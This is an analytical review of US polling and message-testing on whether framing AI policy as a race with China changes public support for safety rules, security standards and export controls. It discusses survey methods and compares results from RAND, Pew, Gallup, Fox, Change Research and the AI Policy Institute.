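# China Framing and Public Support for AI Safety Measures: The Polling and Message-Testing Evidence

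## The China arguments about AI and how polls test them

China framing is the practice of presenting a decision about artificial intelligence (AI) as a matter of competition between the United States and China. Both sides of the American debate over AI regulation use it. Officials who want fewer rules for AI companies warn that restricting American developers will let China overtake the United States, while advocates who want more rules warn that China will steal what those developers build. Either side can find a poll to cite, but these polls need careful reading because whether people worry about China and what they want the government to do about AI are separate questions, and different kinds of surveys measure different parts of them.

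### Two arguments from one premise

The race argument holds that the US and China are competing over a technology that will bring economic and military power, that the faster developer will win, and that rules slow developers down, so the US should have as few rules as it can. President Trump made this argument in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register (2025), describes a race "with adversaries" and states, "To win, United States AI companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation." It names no country, but the accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Ensures a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), quotes Trump's warning that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us."

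When a reporter asked in September 2026 whether the industry should slow down or accept regulation, Trump replied that the US was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Two months later he told CBS News that he did not mind safety rules as long as they did not put the US at a marked disadvantage to China, according to *Trump mění postoj k umělé inteligenci*, Refresher's Czech summary of a Reuters report. So the race argument does not have to rule out all regulation. How strongly it counts against a rule depends on how much that rule would slow development.

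The theft argument holds that China may steal or misuse US models, so developers must meet security rules that require them to protect their models and systems from theft and attack. Mahmood (2026) made this argument to a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backs Trump's agenda. He argued that Chinese developers trail by about seven months and lack the capital, talent and chips to catch up honestly, so they take US technology. One method is distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a cheaper model on the answers. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, counted more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Another method is to copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces,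 and run the model without paying to train it. Mahmood concluded that Congress could let the Department of War set minimum security standards for large developers "in order to prevent Beijing from stealing or subverting American AI."

Companies want to protect their secrets, but Mahmood (2026) argues in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that they have little reason to spend enough on protection. When a foreign state steals a model, much of the damage falls on the nation and not on the firm. This argument turns a security problem into a case for regulation.

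The evidence for this chain of argument is uneven. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit. For the theft of model weights, Mahmood relied on what company insiders believe rather than on a documented case. Security rules would also do little against distillation, because distillers get access to the models as customers. Mahmood proposed a separate task force for that problem.

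The theft argument also extends to misuse, because hostile regimes can use American AI without stealing it. *China is using American AI against the U.S* (Crovitz, 2025) described a Chinese security agent who asked ChatGPT to plan a system for monitoring Uyghurs, and state-sponsored hackers who used Claude to attack Western companies and agencies. It called for the government to make developers bar hostile regimes from such uses and report the attempts. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) argued that the light-touch approach of the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan left the most advanced American research open to theft and sabotage.

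The two arguments are hard to tell apart except by their conclusions. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, promoted a bill on the security of AI systems with the line "the U.S. must win the AI race," as MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported. The same line would have fit the executive order against state laws. Nor does anyone have to choose one argument for every policy. The America First Policy Institute, Mahmood's employer, praises Trump for revoking his predecessor's "burdensome" AI order and gaining ground in the race, while Mahmood asks for standards that would bind the labs. The arguments conflict over mandatory rules for developers. One argument is that such rules would slow the U.S. down, and the other is that they would protect its lead.

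A poll finding that most Americans worry about China getting ahead in AI therefore supports neither policy by itself. Two voters could both answer "very concerned" and support opposite bills, one believing that regulators will hold back American companies and the other that those companies do too little to protect their technology from theft. A voter's policy preference depends on this second belief, which a question about concern doesn't measure.

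Experts dispute the second beliefs too. The race argument assumes that rules would make the US lose its lead. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, answered that China has had the world's most burdensome AI regulations for four years and largely caught up during that time. Its 2023 rule on generative AI requires companies to test a model with thousands of sensitive questions before public release, and the model must answer at least 90 percent of them "correctly". Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, conceded that the tests delayed some products for months at first, and he considered capital, talent and computing power more important than policy. His reply works well against the claim that regulation decides the race, but less well against the claim that regulation slows development somewhat. Mahmood, who attributes much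 of China's progress to distillation, would interpret the same history quite differently.

Lohn (2026) questions the premise that the United States and China are in the same race, telling a congressional commission that China "appears to be competing in a different AI race". He says American companies pursue the most capable systems regardless of cost, aiming to build machines that could replace much of the workforce and improve themselves. If he is right, "staying ahead of China" has no single meaning for a poll to measure.

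### The messages that compete with China

Supporters of AI rules can also make their case without mentioning China. They can warn that advanced AI could escape human control or cause mass death (a catastrophe message), or that people could use AI for bioweapons, cyberattacks or terrorism (a misuse message). They can also argue that AI companies should answer for harm and should not set their own rules (an accountability message). Good Morning America reported that consumer advocates made the accountability argument against the AI Action Plan, saying it let technology companies write their own rules.

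Politicians seldom keep these arguments apart. When House members launched an AI safety caucus in November 2026, their press release warned of "catastrophic misuse, loss of control over advanced systems, and threats to national security" (quoted in Smalley 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). A survey using that sentence would test the catastrophe and misuse messages together, with a hint of the theft argument, and its results could not show which message had affected people's answers. Representative George Whitesides, one of the caucus's chairs, had already tied theft to safety in a different way. He said in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* that each month China fails to steal American progress is a month to build safeguards.

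The misuse and theft arguments overlap most, since a message about Chinese hackers using an American model fits both. A well-made test separates them by culprit. The theft argument names China, while a misuse message can just as easily name a terrorist cell or a lone criminal.

### What people can be for or against

A study also has to choose which measures to ask about after the message. The usual ones differ in what they do and whom they burden.

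| Outcome | What a supporter wants | Who carries the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Security rules | Developers must protect models and systems from theft and attack | US AI developers |
| Export controls | The government limits foreign access to advanced chips and similar technology | Chip makers, data-centre operators, foreign buyers |
| Pre-release testing | Outsiders examine a powerful model before its release | Developers with a model ready to launch |
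| Regulation in general | More government control over AI, in whatever form | Developers and often the firms that use AI |
| Faster development | Companies build more capable systems sooner | The public, if haste adds risk |
| Military investment | The government spends more on AI for the armed forces | Taxpayers |
| Cooperation with China | The two governments agree on common rules or share warnings | Both governments, which give up some freedom of action |

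Support for one of these arguments does little to predict support for another, as Trump's positions around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 illustrate. He told the other leaders that the US would "oppose any form of robust regulation". Days earlier, his Commerce Department had issued a rule to keep China from reaching advanced American chips through data centres in five other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*. He later told Fox News that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, would work together on reasonable AI rules, as Reuters' *Trump says he and Xi want moderate AI rules* recounts. Asking him only whether he was tough on China would have revealed almost nothing about these positions.

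Belief in the theft argument does not necessarily mean support for security rules either, because the argument can also justify other policies. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed Moolenaar's bill, which would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a security playbook for AI (MacKenzie, *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”*). But when the White House accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April 2026, the same group asked for a halt to exports of advanced chips, as Defense One (2026) reported. IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* suggests that Washington consider trade blacklisting and sanctions for the firms responsible. Export halts, blacklisting and sanctions fall mainly on chip sellers and Chinese companies, so an American voter can favour all three without wanting new duties on American labs.

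Some labels cover two different policies. Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary pre-release testing, with government access to a model for up to 30 days, and expressly rules out mandatory licensing. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a bill from Representative Josh Gottheimer would require developers to give covered models to the NSA before release and, generally, to act on the agency's recommendations before releasing them. Supporters of either policy would answer yes to "Should the government test powerful AI models before release?"

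### The survey instruments

In an agree/disagree item, people say whether they accept a single statement, such as "The US must stay ahead of China in AI." This measures an opinion they already hold, or at least one they will endorse when asked. Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they hear, and nobody has to give anything up by agreeing. If 80 percent of respondents agree with that statement and 80 percent also agree that AI needs safety rules, at least 60 percent must have agreed with both, but neither figure shows what those people would do if the goals conflicted.

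A trade-off question makes respondents choose between two goals, as in *Which matters more: strong safety rules for AI, or developing AI faster than China?* The answers show which goal people rank first when they have to choose, which is useful to someone whose opponents will present the choice that way. But the wording assumes the race argument's main point, that safety rules conflict with keeping the lead. A respondent who shares Sheehan's view has no answer that fits. The choice makes even less sense to someone persuaded by the theft argument, which holds that certain rules are how the US keeps its lead.

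In MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling, people see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling, over several rounds. For example, they might choose the most and least convincing of four reasons to regulate AI. The simplest score is a message's "best" picks minus its "worst" picks, divided by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 1,000 times, with 300 "best" and 100 "worst" picks, scores 0.2. Every round adds one "best" and one "worst" pick, so if all the messages appear equally often, the scores sum to zero however good or bad the set is as a whole. Some message will therefore rank first even if none of them would change anyone's mind. People may well also call a message convincing because they already believed it.

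In a dial test, people listen to a speech or an advertisement and turn a dial or move a slider up when they like what they hear and down when they don't. The averaged line shows a speechwriter the phrase at which approval rose or fell, perhaps when the speaker said "China". The test records reactions to words, and a listener can enjoy a line about beating China without changing their opinion of security rules.

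Only a framing experiment can show that a message changes minds. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give each group a different message or none, and then ask everyone the same question. For example, half the sample might read that China is stealing American AI models while the other half reads nothing, and all are then asked whether AI companies should meet federal security standards. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in party, age and existing views of China. If 62 percent of those who read the message support the standards and 55 percent of the others do, the treatment effect is the difference, 7 points, give or take sampling error. Asking the same people before and after a message is a poor substitute, since their answers may shift because the survey made them think about the subject or because they guessed what the pollster wants.

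Random assignment matters most, and researchers can add it to the other formats. If a random half of the sample gets a trade-off question that mentions China and the other half gets the same question without the mention, the difference between their answers measures the mention's effect. An experiment that compares the race argument with a catastrophe message, without a control group, can show which works better but not whether either works better than no message. The outcome measured must also match the claim. An experiment that finds a change in support for export controls does not show whether the message changes support for security rules. Most survey experiments of this kind also measure responses only minutes after people read a message once, without an opposing argument.

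## Polls that set AI safety rules against staying ahead of China

Some polls ask Americans how much they care whether the United States leads China in AI, and about three in four care at least somewhat. Others ask people to choose between safety rules and speed, and most choose the rules. Many people belong to both majorities, so either finding alone gives a lopsided idea of what the public wants.

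### How much people care about leading

In spring 2025 RAND, an American policy research institute, surveyed 2,000 members of its American Life Panel and weighted their answers to match the US population. It asked how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI, on a scale from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent gave a score of 6 or higher and 37 percent gave a 10. RAND also asked how concerned people would be if China became the leader, and 72 percent again gave a score of 6 or higher, while 38 percent gave a 10.

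A 6 is only one step above the middle of that scale, so the 72 percent includes people with a mild preference. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults that offered answers in words instead of numbers. In that survey, 43 percent called US leadership in developing AI extremely or very important, 34 percent called it somewhat important, and 22 percent thought it mattered little or not at all. Including the "somewhat important" answers brings the total to 77 percent. The drop from 72 to 43 therefore probably comes from which answers each organisation counted, and is not evidence that Americans lost interest in leading within a year.

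RAND also found that, among people of the same sex, education and age, those who felt more familiar with AI applications put a higher value on US leadership but were no more worried about China taking the lead. RAND interprets this to mean that people who know the technology want the US to seize an opportunity, while worry about Chinese leadership comes from a broader view of China that has little to do with AI. That is plausible, though a single survey can't show that learning about AI changes what people value. If it did, the value people place on leading should be rising, since Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) found that the share of adults who call themselves very or somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 60 to 68 percent in a year. RAND and Pew used scales too different to tell whether it is.

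Americans use Chinese products despite their concern about China. RAND pointed out that the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app in both major US app stores after its release in January 2025, and that a third of American adults use TikTok.

RAND concluded from its two 72 percent figures that the public "appears to agree that winning that race should be a top national priority." But neither question asked people to rank that goal against others. The questions also didn't mention rules, so a score of 10 is as consistent with the theft argument as with the race argument.

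Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 79 percent of adults said it was important for the US to have more advanced AI than other countries. In addition, 80 percent wanted the government to keep its rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. If the whole sample answered both questions, at least 59 percent of adults gave both answers, or about three in four of those who wanted the US to be ahead.

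Supporters of regulation can make the reverse mistake with a poll that Jones (2026) reported for the news site Semafor in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*. AI guardrails and copyright protection each had more support in the poll than the idea that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Voters could endorse all of these ideas, so the poll does not show that they would pick guardrails over beating China, though the headline could easily be read that way. The Human Artistry Campaign, which commissioned the poll, also had an interest in the result, because it is a coalition of creative organisations representing actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens and copyright protects. The finding on guardrails fits what other pollsters have found, but it gives little evidence of what voters would give up to get them.

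### Questions that make people choose

In a survey run with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American technological competitiveness, Gallup had respondents choose between keeping the rules and developing AI faster. Eighty percent would keep the rules even if that meant slower development, 9 percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules, and 11 percent were unsure. Most respondents made this choice knowing that other countries were competing, since 85 percent agreed that a global competition for the most advanced AI had already begun.

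A Democratic firm and a Republican firm jointly conduct Fox News polls. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that about 8 in 10 registered voters favoured developing AI carefully to manage potential risks to the US, while the other 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Five months later, Fox asked voters, without mentioning China, whether AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. Eighty percent chose the public interest and 19 percent chose innovation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

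Of these polls, those by the company Change Research included the most serious downside to regulation. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) cites three of its surveys, but only the April 2026 result concerns the trade-off with China. In that survey of 2,702 registered voters, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the US might cede its lead in AI to China. In March 2025, a majority of 2,299 registered voters preferred stricter rules at home even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Swartz cites a February 2026 survey of 1,741 voters only for the public mood. Seventy percent expected AI to make their lives somewhat or very different within five years, and of that group, 43 percent expected a change for the worse and 25 percent a change for the better.

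*Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page set of results from an online sample of likely voters, has the shortest version of the question. It asked respondents to choose safety or innovation as the priority for AI, without explaining either, and 76 percent chose safety.

| Source | Dates and sample | Pollster or sponsor | The choice, shortened | Result | Cautious option by party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
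| Swartz | March 23–28, 2025; 2,299 registered voters | Change Research | Stricter rules at home, even if US companies become less competitive globally | Majority for stricter rules | Majority in each party |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025; US adults | Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure | Dem 88, Ind 79, Rep 79 |
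| Balara | December 12–15, 2025; 1,001 registered voters | Fox News | Careful approach to manage risks to the US, or rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid | Majority in each party, larger among Democrats than Republicans |
| Swartz | April 3–7, 2026; 2,702 registered voters | Change Research | Stricter rules, even if the US potentially cedes its AI lead to China | Majority for stricter rules | More Republicans for than against |
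| Balara | May 15–18, 2026; 1,002 registered voters | Fox News | Regulation should first protect the public interest, or first promote innovation | 80% public interest, 19% innovation | Dem 83, Ind 82, Rep 77 |
| *Trump and AI* | September 15–16, 2026; 1,007 likely voters | Not named | Safety or innovation as the top priority | 76% safety, 12% innovation, 11% not sure | Dem 80, Ind 77, Rep 73 |

These polls are not the only ones on the subject, but their wording ranges from a bare pair of words to an explicit warning about losing to China, and in each of them more respondents chose caution than the alternative. The parties differ more on the value of leading than on whether to give up safety for speed. In the three polls with figures for each party, Republicans were 6 to 9 points less likely than Democrats to choose caution, whereas Pew found that 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent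 of Democrats consider US leadership extremely or very important.

### What the cautious option promises

A choice between two options depends on how attractive each one sounds, and the cautious option in these questions often sounds very attractive. In the December Fox poll, that option was a "careful approach" that would manage risks to the country. Few people are against being careful, and the option did not mention rules.

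The roughly 80 percent of voters who wanted a careful approach in the Fox poll can't all be counted as supporters of mandatory rules. When Fox asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent named the tech industry itself, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president, while about 1 in 10 wanted no regulation. The three government answers add up to 61 percent, so nearly one voter in five must have wanted caution without wanting any branch of government to oversee AI.

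Gallup did mention rules, but it asked about maintaining them. People who think current rules are about right would choose that option, and so would people who want far more. A question without a trade-off helps to separate the two groups. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) reports a survey of 1,330 adult citizens, conducted in February and March 2026, that asked whether the government had done too much or too little to regulate AI. Sixty-five percent answered too little, 26 percent about the right amount and 8 percent too much. That 8 percent is close to the 9 percent who told Gallup they would reduce rules for speed. Gallup's 80 percent is best read as evidence that very few Americans want to trade away safety rules for speed, not that 80 percent want new ones.

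The Gallup poll also shows little about security rules in particular. Gallup did not ask which rules people wanted to maintain, and many respondents may have taken "data security" to mean the privacy of their own data rather than a requirement that AI companies guard their models against Chinese spies.

The wording of the alternative to regulation also matters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that required safeguards won all six of its forced choices, but the alternative was unappealing because it placed all responsibility on the users of AI.

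### What the fast option promises

A trade-off question can present staying ahead of China as a reason for speed, or falling behind as a possible result of caution. The December Fox poll did the first. It did not tell people that the US would fall behind if they chose the careful approach, so they could assume that a careful America would lead anyway. Change Research's April question made that assumption much harder to hold by saying that the rules could cause the US to lose its lead, and a majority still chose the rules.

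The Fox poll of May 2026 suggests that the mention of China does not explain the gap between Gallup's 9 percent for speed and Fox's 20 percent, because 19 percent chose innovation in that poll although the choice did not include China. The Fox polls also left almost nobody undecided, while 11 percent of Gallup's respondents were unsure. Excluding those respondents would raise Gallup's share for speed only to about 10 percent, so the Fox format or the Fox sample of registered voters may produce a larger minority for speed whatever the wording.

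The two Fox polls had similar totals, at about 80 percent, but opposite age patterns. In December, voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and older to favour a careful approach. In May, 88 percent of voters 65 and older put the public interest first, compared with 66 percent of those under 30. The mention of China may have drawn some older voters towards speed in December. That would fit Pew's survey, in which 56 percent of people 65 and older called US leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. But the options differed in other ways too, and younger voters may like the word "innovation" better than "rapid advancement". Fox did not randomly assign the two wordings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the reversal came from mentioning China.

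### Does caution survive the harshest wording?

Change Research's April 2026 question is the hardest test in the table because "stricter rules" is a less appealing label than "a careful approach" and the question presents the lead over China as being at risk. A majority still favors rules, but that claim needs some qualification.

Swartz reports a majority but not its size, which could be 51 percent or 75. The company requires a sign-up for its data portal to see the full cross-tabulations. The 80 percent figure from Gallup or Fox isn't a substitute because those respondents answered milder questions.

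Support among Republicans also looks weaker. For the 2025 question about global competitiveness, Swartz reports majorities in every party. For the 2026 question about China, he writes only that more Republicans want regulation than oppose it, which could mean less than a majority, such as 45% to 40%. Naming China as the winner may have reduced Republican support for the rules, as may a year of Republican leaders warning about China. It's also possible that the numbers are similar and Swartz just described them differently.

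The tradeoff is also weaker than it looks. The title of Swartz's article refers to "falling behind China", but respondents weighed only a potential loss of the lead. People who doubted that regulation would have this effect could choose the rules without expecting to lose anything. The tradeoff also assumes that the United States has a lead. When Pew asked which country was more advanced in developing AI, 36 percent of adults said China and only 12 percent said the United States. Another 18 percent thought the two were about equal, and 33 percent weren't sure. Most Americans, then, would not confidently say that their country is ahead. A warning about losing the lead may frighten them less than it would frighten a member of Congress who has heard that China trails by about seven months, as Mahmood testified.

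None of the six questions presented the loss of the US lead as certain or described the consequences of a Chinese lead. A tougher question would offer a choice between strict safety rules with China building the most powerful AI first and weak rules with the US building it first. It could add that the winner would gain a military advantage. Support for rules might well fall, but these polls can't show by how much. An advocate can use them to claim that most voters prefer stricter rules when told the US might lose its lead, but not that four in five Americans would accept falling behind China.

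### Polls from autumn 2026

By September 2026, the public was hearing leaders of AI companies call for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and Trump argue against one because of China (*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted the poll behind that story, interviewing 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the US was developing too quickly (76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans), while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly.

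The same poll asked people to rate several goals for government policy one at a time. About 8 in 10 called keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. The poll didn't present the goals as conflicting or make people choose between them. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to rate competition highly, which fits Pew's result from June, while the parties largely agreed on human control.

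One respondent, a science teacher in Utah, rejected the race argument, telling the AP she couldn't understand the reasoning of "they're doing it, so we have to do it."

A September CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, reported in *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most thought the US must develop AI faster than China. But the most common view on pace was that AI development should slow down, though very few people wanted to stop it. Some respondents may want both countries to slow down with the US still ahead. Others may have agreed with each idea without comparing them. A campaign that quoted only one of these findings could mislead people about the poll as a whole.

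Public demand for more AI regulation grew over the year when the question mentioned no tradeoff. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66 percent wanted more regulation in October 2026, up 6 points from December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less. Support for more regulation was 74 percent among Democrats, 61 percent among Republicans and 56 percent among independents. The public did not turn against regulation even though the president repeatedly made the race argument that year, but the trend can't show whether support would have grown faster without that argument.

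### An experiment in seven countries

In each of the polls above, all respondents saw the same pair of options, so readers can only guess which words influenced their answers. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, instead used a conjoint experiment, in which people compare whole proposals whose features the researchers vary at random. This shows how much each feature raises or lowers a proposal's appeal.

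In December 2025, the survey company Dynata surveyed 14,239 adults from its online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person judged nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or innovation, was written by either government authorities or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally.

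Aiming at safety rather than innovation had the largest effect, making a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to win. That was roughly four times the effect of who wrote it or where it applied. It means safety proposals won about 56 percent of the time and innovation proposals about 44 percent. Both figures are pulled towards 50 because the two proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of the pairs. Where the aims differed, the safety proposal must have won about 60 percent of the time.

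That is a clear preference, though a much smaller one than the 80 percent in the American polls, partly because people were also weighing who would write the rules and at what level. Inattention also weakened it. Among the American respondents, 43 percent failed a deliberately hard attention check, and preferences were slightly stronger among people who passed. The losing option also differed from those in the polls, because people who chose a proposal to strengthen innovation were still choosing regulation. Even the less popular features received average ratings above the midpoint of the scale.

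The preference for safety was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Respondents in China also leaned toward safety, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). It became significant when Lundgren and Tallberg left out the survey weights.

Support for regulation in general was high in China. Asked whether AI requires regulation, Chinese respondents averaged 5.59 on a scale from 1 to 7, the highest of the seven countries, and Americans averaged 5.40. This doesn't show that the Chinese want regulation more than Americans do, because Chinese respondents also rated every proposal in the experiment higher than other people did, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to survey-answering habits. The result is still evidence against one assumption behind the race argument, that a cautious America is competing with a country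 whose people want AI without limits. It is weaker evidence against the argument itself, because China is an autocracy and its leaders can ignore what the public wants when deciding how fast to develop AI.

None of the proposals mentioned a rival country or the risk of falling behind one, so the experiment does not test the China argument directly. Its warfare questions come closest, because before answering them people read about the benefits of military AI, including an advantage on the battlefield, along with its risks. They preferred safety about as strongly for warfare as for the workplace and policing.

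Political ideology made little difference to any of these choices, but social position did. People with high education, high income and a professional or managerial job still leaned towards safety, but the effect of a safety aim on their choices was 8.5 percentage points smaller than among people with none of those characteristics.

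## Support for particular rules when China is the stated reason

People who make the theft argument want voters to back particular rules, such as security standards for AI developers. To measure support for such a rule, a pollster has to describe it, give a foreign threat as the reason for it and ask whether people support or oppose it. Most polls of this kind come from the AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that, according to TIME, advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. Its sister organisation campaigns for AI legislation. The institute has an interest in the results, but it publishes its questions in full, so anyone can check the wording.

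### The foreign threat as a reason for caution

In late June 2024 the institute interviewed 1,040 Americans, and TIME presented the results as evidence that voters doubt the race argument. Seventy-five percent of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Asked to choose between two uses for America's lead, half of voters wanted the US to impose safety limits and tough testing so that no country would build a powerful AI system, while 23 percent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

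The first question defined the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US, so a voter could choose caution out of fear of China. The cautious option in the second question also dealt with China, because it would have the US use its lead to hold every country back. So these voters preferred restriction to speed as a way of handling threats from abroad. How many would have chosen caution without a foreign threat is unknown.

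The same poll found that 63 percent wanted to make it illegal to export powerful models to potential adversaries like China, while 14 percent disagreed. Support was 73 percent among Republicans and 59 percent among Democrats. Majorities also wanted AI companies to adopt stricter security and worried that China would steal the companies' most powerful models.

In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people which kind of policy they preferred for keeping a lead over China. This comes close to testing the theft argument against the race argument. *AIPI Toplines* (2025) reports that 45 percent chose export controls and security requirements to restrict China's ability to develop powerful AI quickly, 25 percent chose subsidies and limits on regulation to speed America up, and 30 percent were unsure. Republicans preferred the restrictions by 45 to 27 percent, and Democrats by a similar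 47 to 22.

Each option combined two policies, so someone might have chosen the restrictions for the export controls alone, or rejected the second option because they disliked subsidies. With 30 percent unsure, the restrictions also fell short of a majority. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption that people who want to stay ahead of China want fewer rules.

### Nine proposals from June 2026

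The AI Policy Institute ran two national polls of likely voters in June 2026, surveying 1,007 people on June 10 and 11 and 1,023 people on June 18. The table shows the percentage in favour of nine proposals. The wording and results come from the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) and, for the three chip bills at the bottom, its *Export Control Toplines* (2026).

| Proposal | Foreign threat in the question | All | Dem | Rep | Rep minus Dem |
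|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests of advanced models for national security risks | None | 59 | 56 | 65 | +9 |
| Formal safety review before release | None | 65 | 64 | 66 | +2 |
| Safety tests that companies must conduct before release | "Adversaries", in the supporters' argument | 71 | 72 | 72 | 0 |
| Cybersecurity requirements for AI developers | "Foreign governments" | 70 | 65 | 71 | +6 |
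| Export controls on AI software and hardware | China and Russia | 64 | 61 | 72 | +11 |
| Safety standards shared with other countries | China, in the opponents' argument | 55 | 55 | 49 | −6 |
| Chip Security Act | "Banned countries or users" | 60 | 57 | 68 | +11 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | "Countries of concern" | 66 | 63 | 72 | +9 |
| MATCH Act | China | 63 | 59 | 77 | +18 |

The Chip Security Act would make exporters of advanced chips add checks and report signs of diversion. The AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, and the MATCH Act would hold companies in allied countries to American limits on selling chipmaking equipment to China.

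Three of the nine questions mention China by name. Two are about exports, and the third presents China as a reason to oppose the proposal. The question closest to the theft argument is about cybersecurity requirements to "prevent foreign governments from obtaining access to proprietary AI technology." Seventy percent supported them after reading that critics feared costly compliance and slower development. Supporters of security rules can fairly cite that figure, but the question did not warn about China, and voters may have been thinking of Russia or of no country in particular.

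The institute also asked people to choose between two goals. By 71 to 17 percent, including 77 percent of Democrats and 74 percent of Republicans, they put keeping powerful AI out of the hands of "America's enemies" and maintaining the country's strategic advantage ahead of giving developers the freedom to innovate. A week later, the split on a similar question was 67 to 21. Voters also preferred restricting chip sales when national security requires it to helping American companies sell more, by 64 to 25. The AI Policy Institute's director, Daniel Colson, concluded in *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) that voters "consistently place security first." These results support him when the alternative is innovation or sales, but the goal of keeping AI from enemies doesn't determine which rule a legislator should pass.

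### Why the 12-point gap is not a framing effect

In its report on the June survey, the AI Policy Institute calls eight questions about federal oversight "framings" and says that support ranges from 59 to 78 percent depending on the framing. Its chart labels the question with the lowest support, 59 percent, "Federal national-security testing" and another, with 71 percent, "Mandatory pre-release safety testing". Someone who reads only the labels could conclude that mentioning national security lowers support for a testing rule by 12 points.

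The full questions describe different policies. The question at 59 percent describes the federal government as having worked with AI companies "to let government experts test" their most advanced models. The question at 71 percent is about a bill in Congress that would require companies to conduct tests themselves. A voter who distrusts the government, or the current administration, could oppose the first and support the second without contradiction. The critics' arguments also differ, with those in the first question warning of government influence over private companies and slower American development, and those in the second warning of slower innovation and too much government control over AI.

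The labels are also misleading about the wording. The "national-security" question lists cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks as risks but mentions no adversary, and it ends by asking whether people support "government safety testing on AI models". In the "safety" question, supporters say the bill would stop adversaries from exploiting unsafe American technology. The same faulty method could therefore be used to argue that mentioning adversaries adds 12 points.

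Only a framing experiment on a single policy could show that wording caused the gap. The institute reports that it ran such experiments, with split samples, on several topics and that they produced the range from 59 to 78 percent. But the crosstabs published by the AI Policy Institute (2026), which break answers down by group, count all 1,007 respondents for the testing bill, so no random half received that question in place of another. The toplines also don't mark the national-security question as one for a subsample, though they mark other questions that went only to some people.

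Question order could also matter. If respondents saw the questions in the published order, their first question on AI was the national-security one, and the question on the testing bill came 20 questions later. By then they had read about bioweapons, loss of control and foreign governments seeking American technology, any of which could have made a testing requirement seem more urgent.

### Identical wording in January and June

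Support for export controls on AI software and hardware differed by 14 points, more than the disputed 12, between two AI Policy Institute polls that used identical wording. *Generic Toplines* (2026) shows 50 percent in support, 23 percent opposed and 27 percent unsure in a January 2026 survey of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts. Support was 64 percent in the national poll in June.

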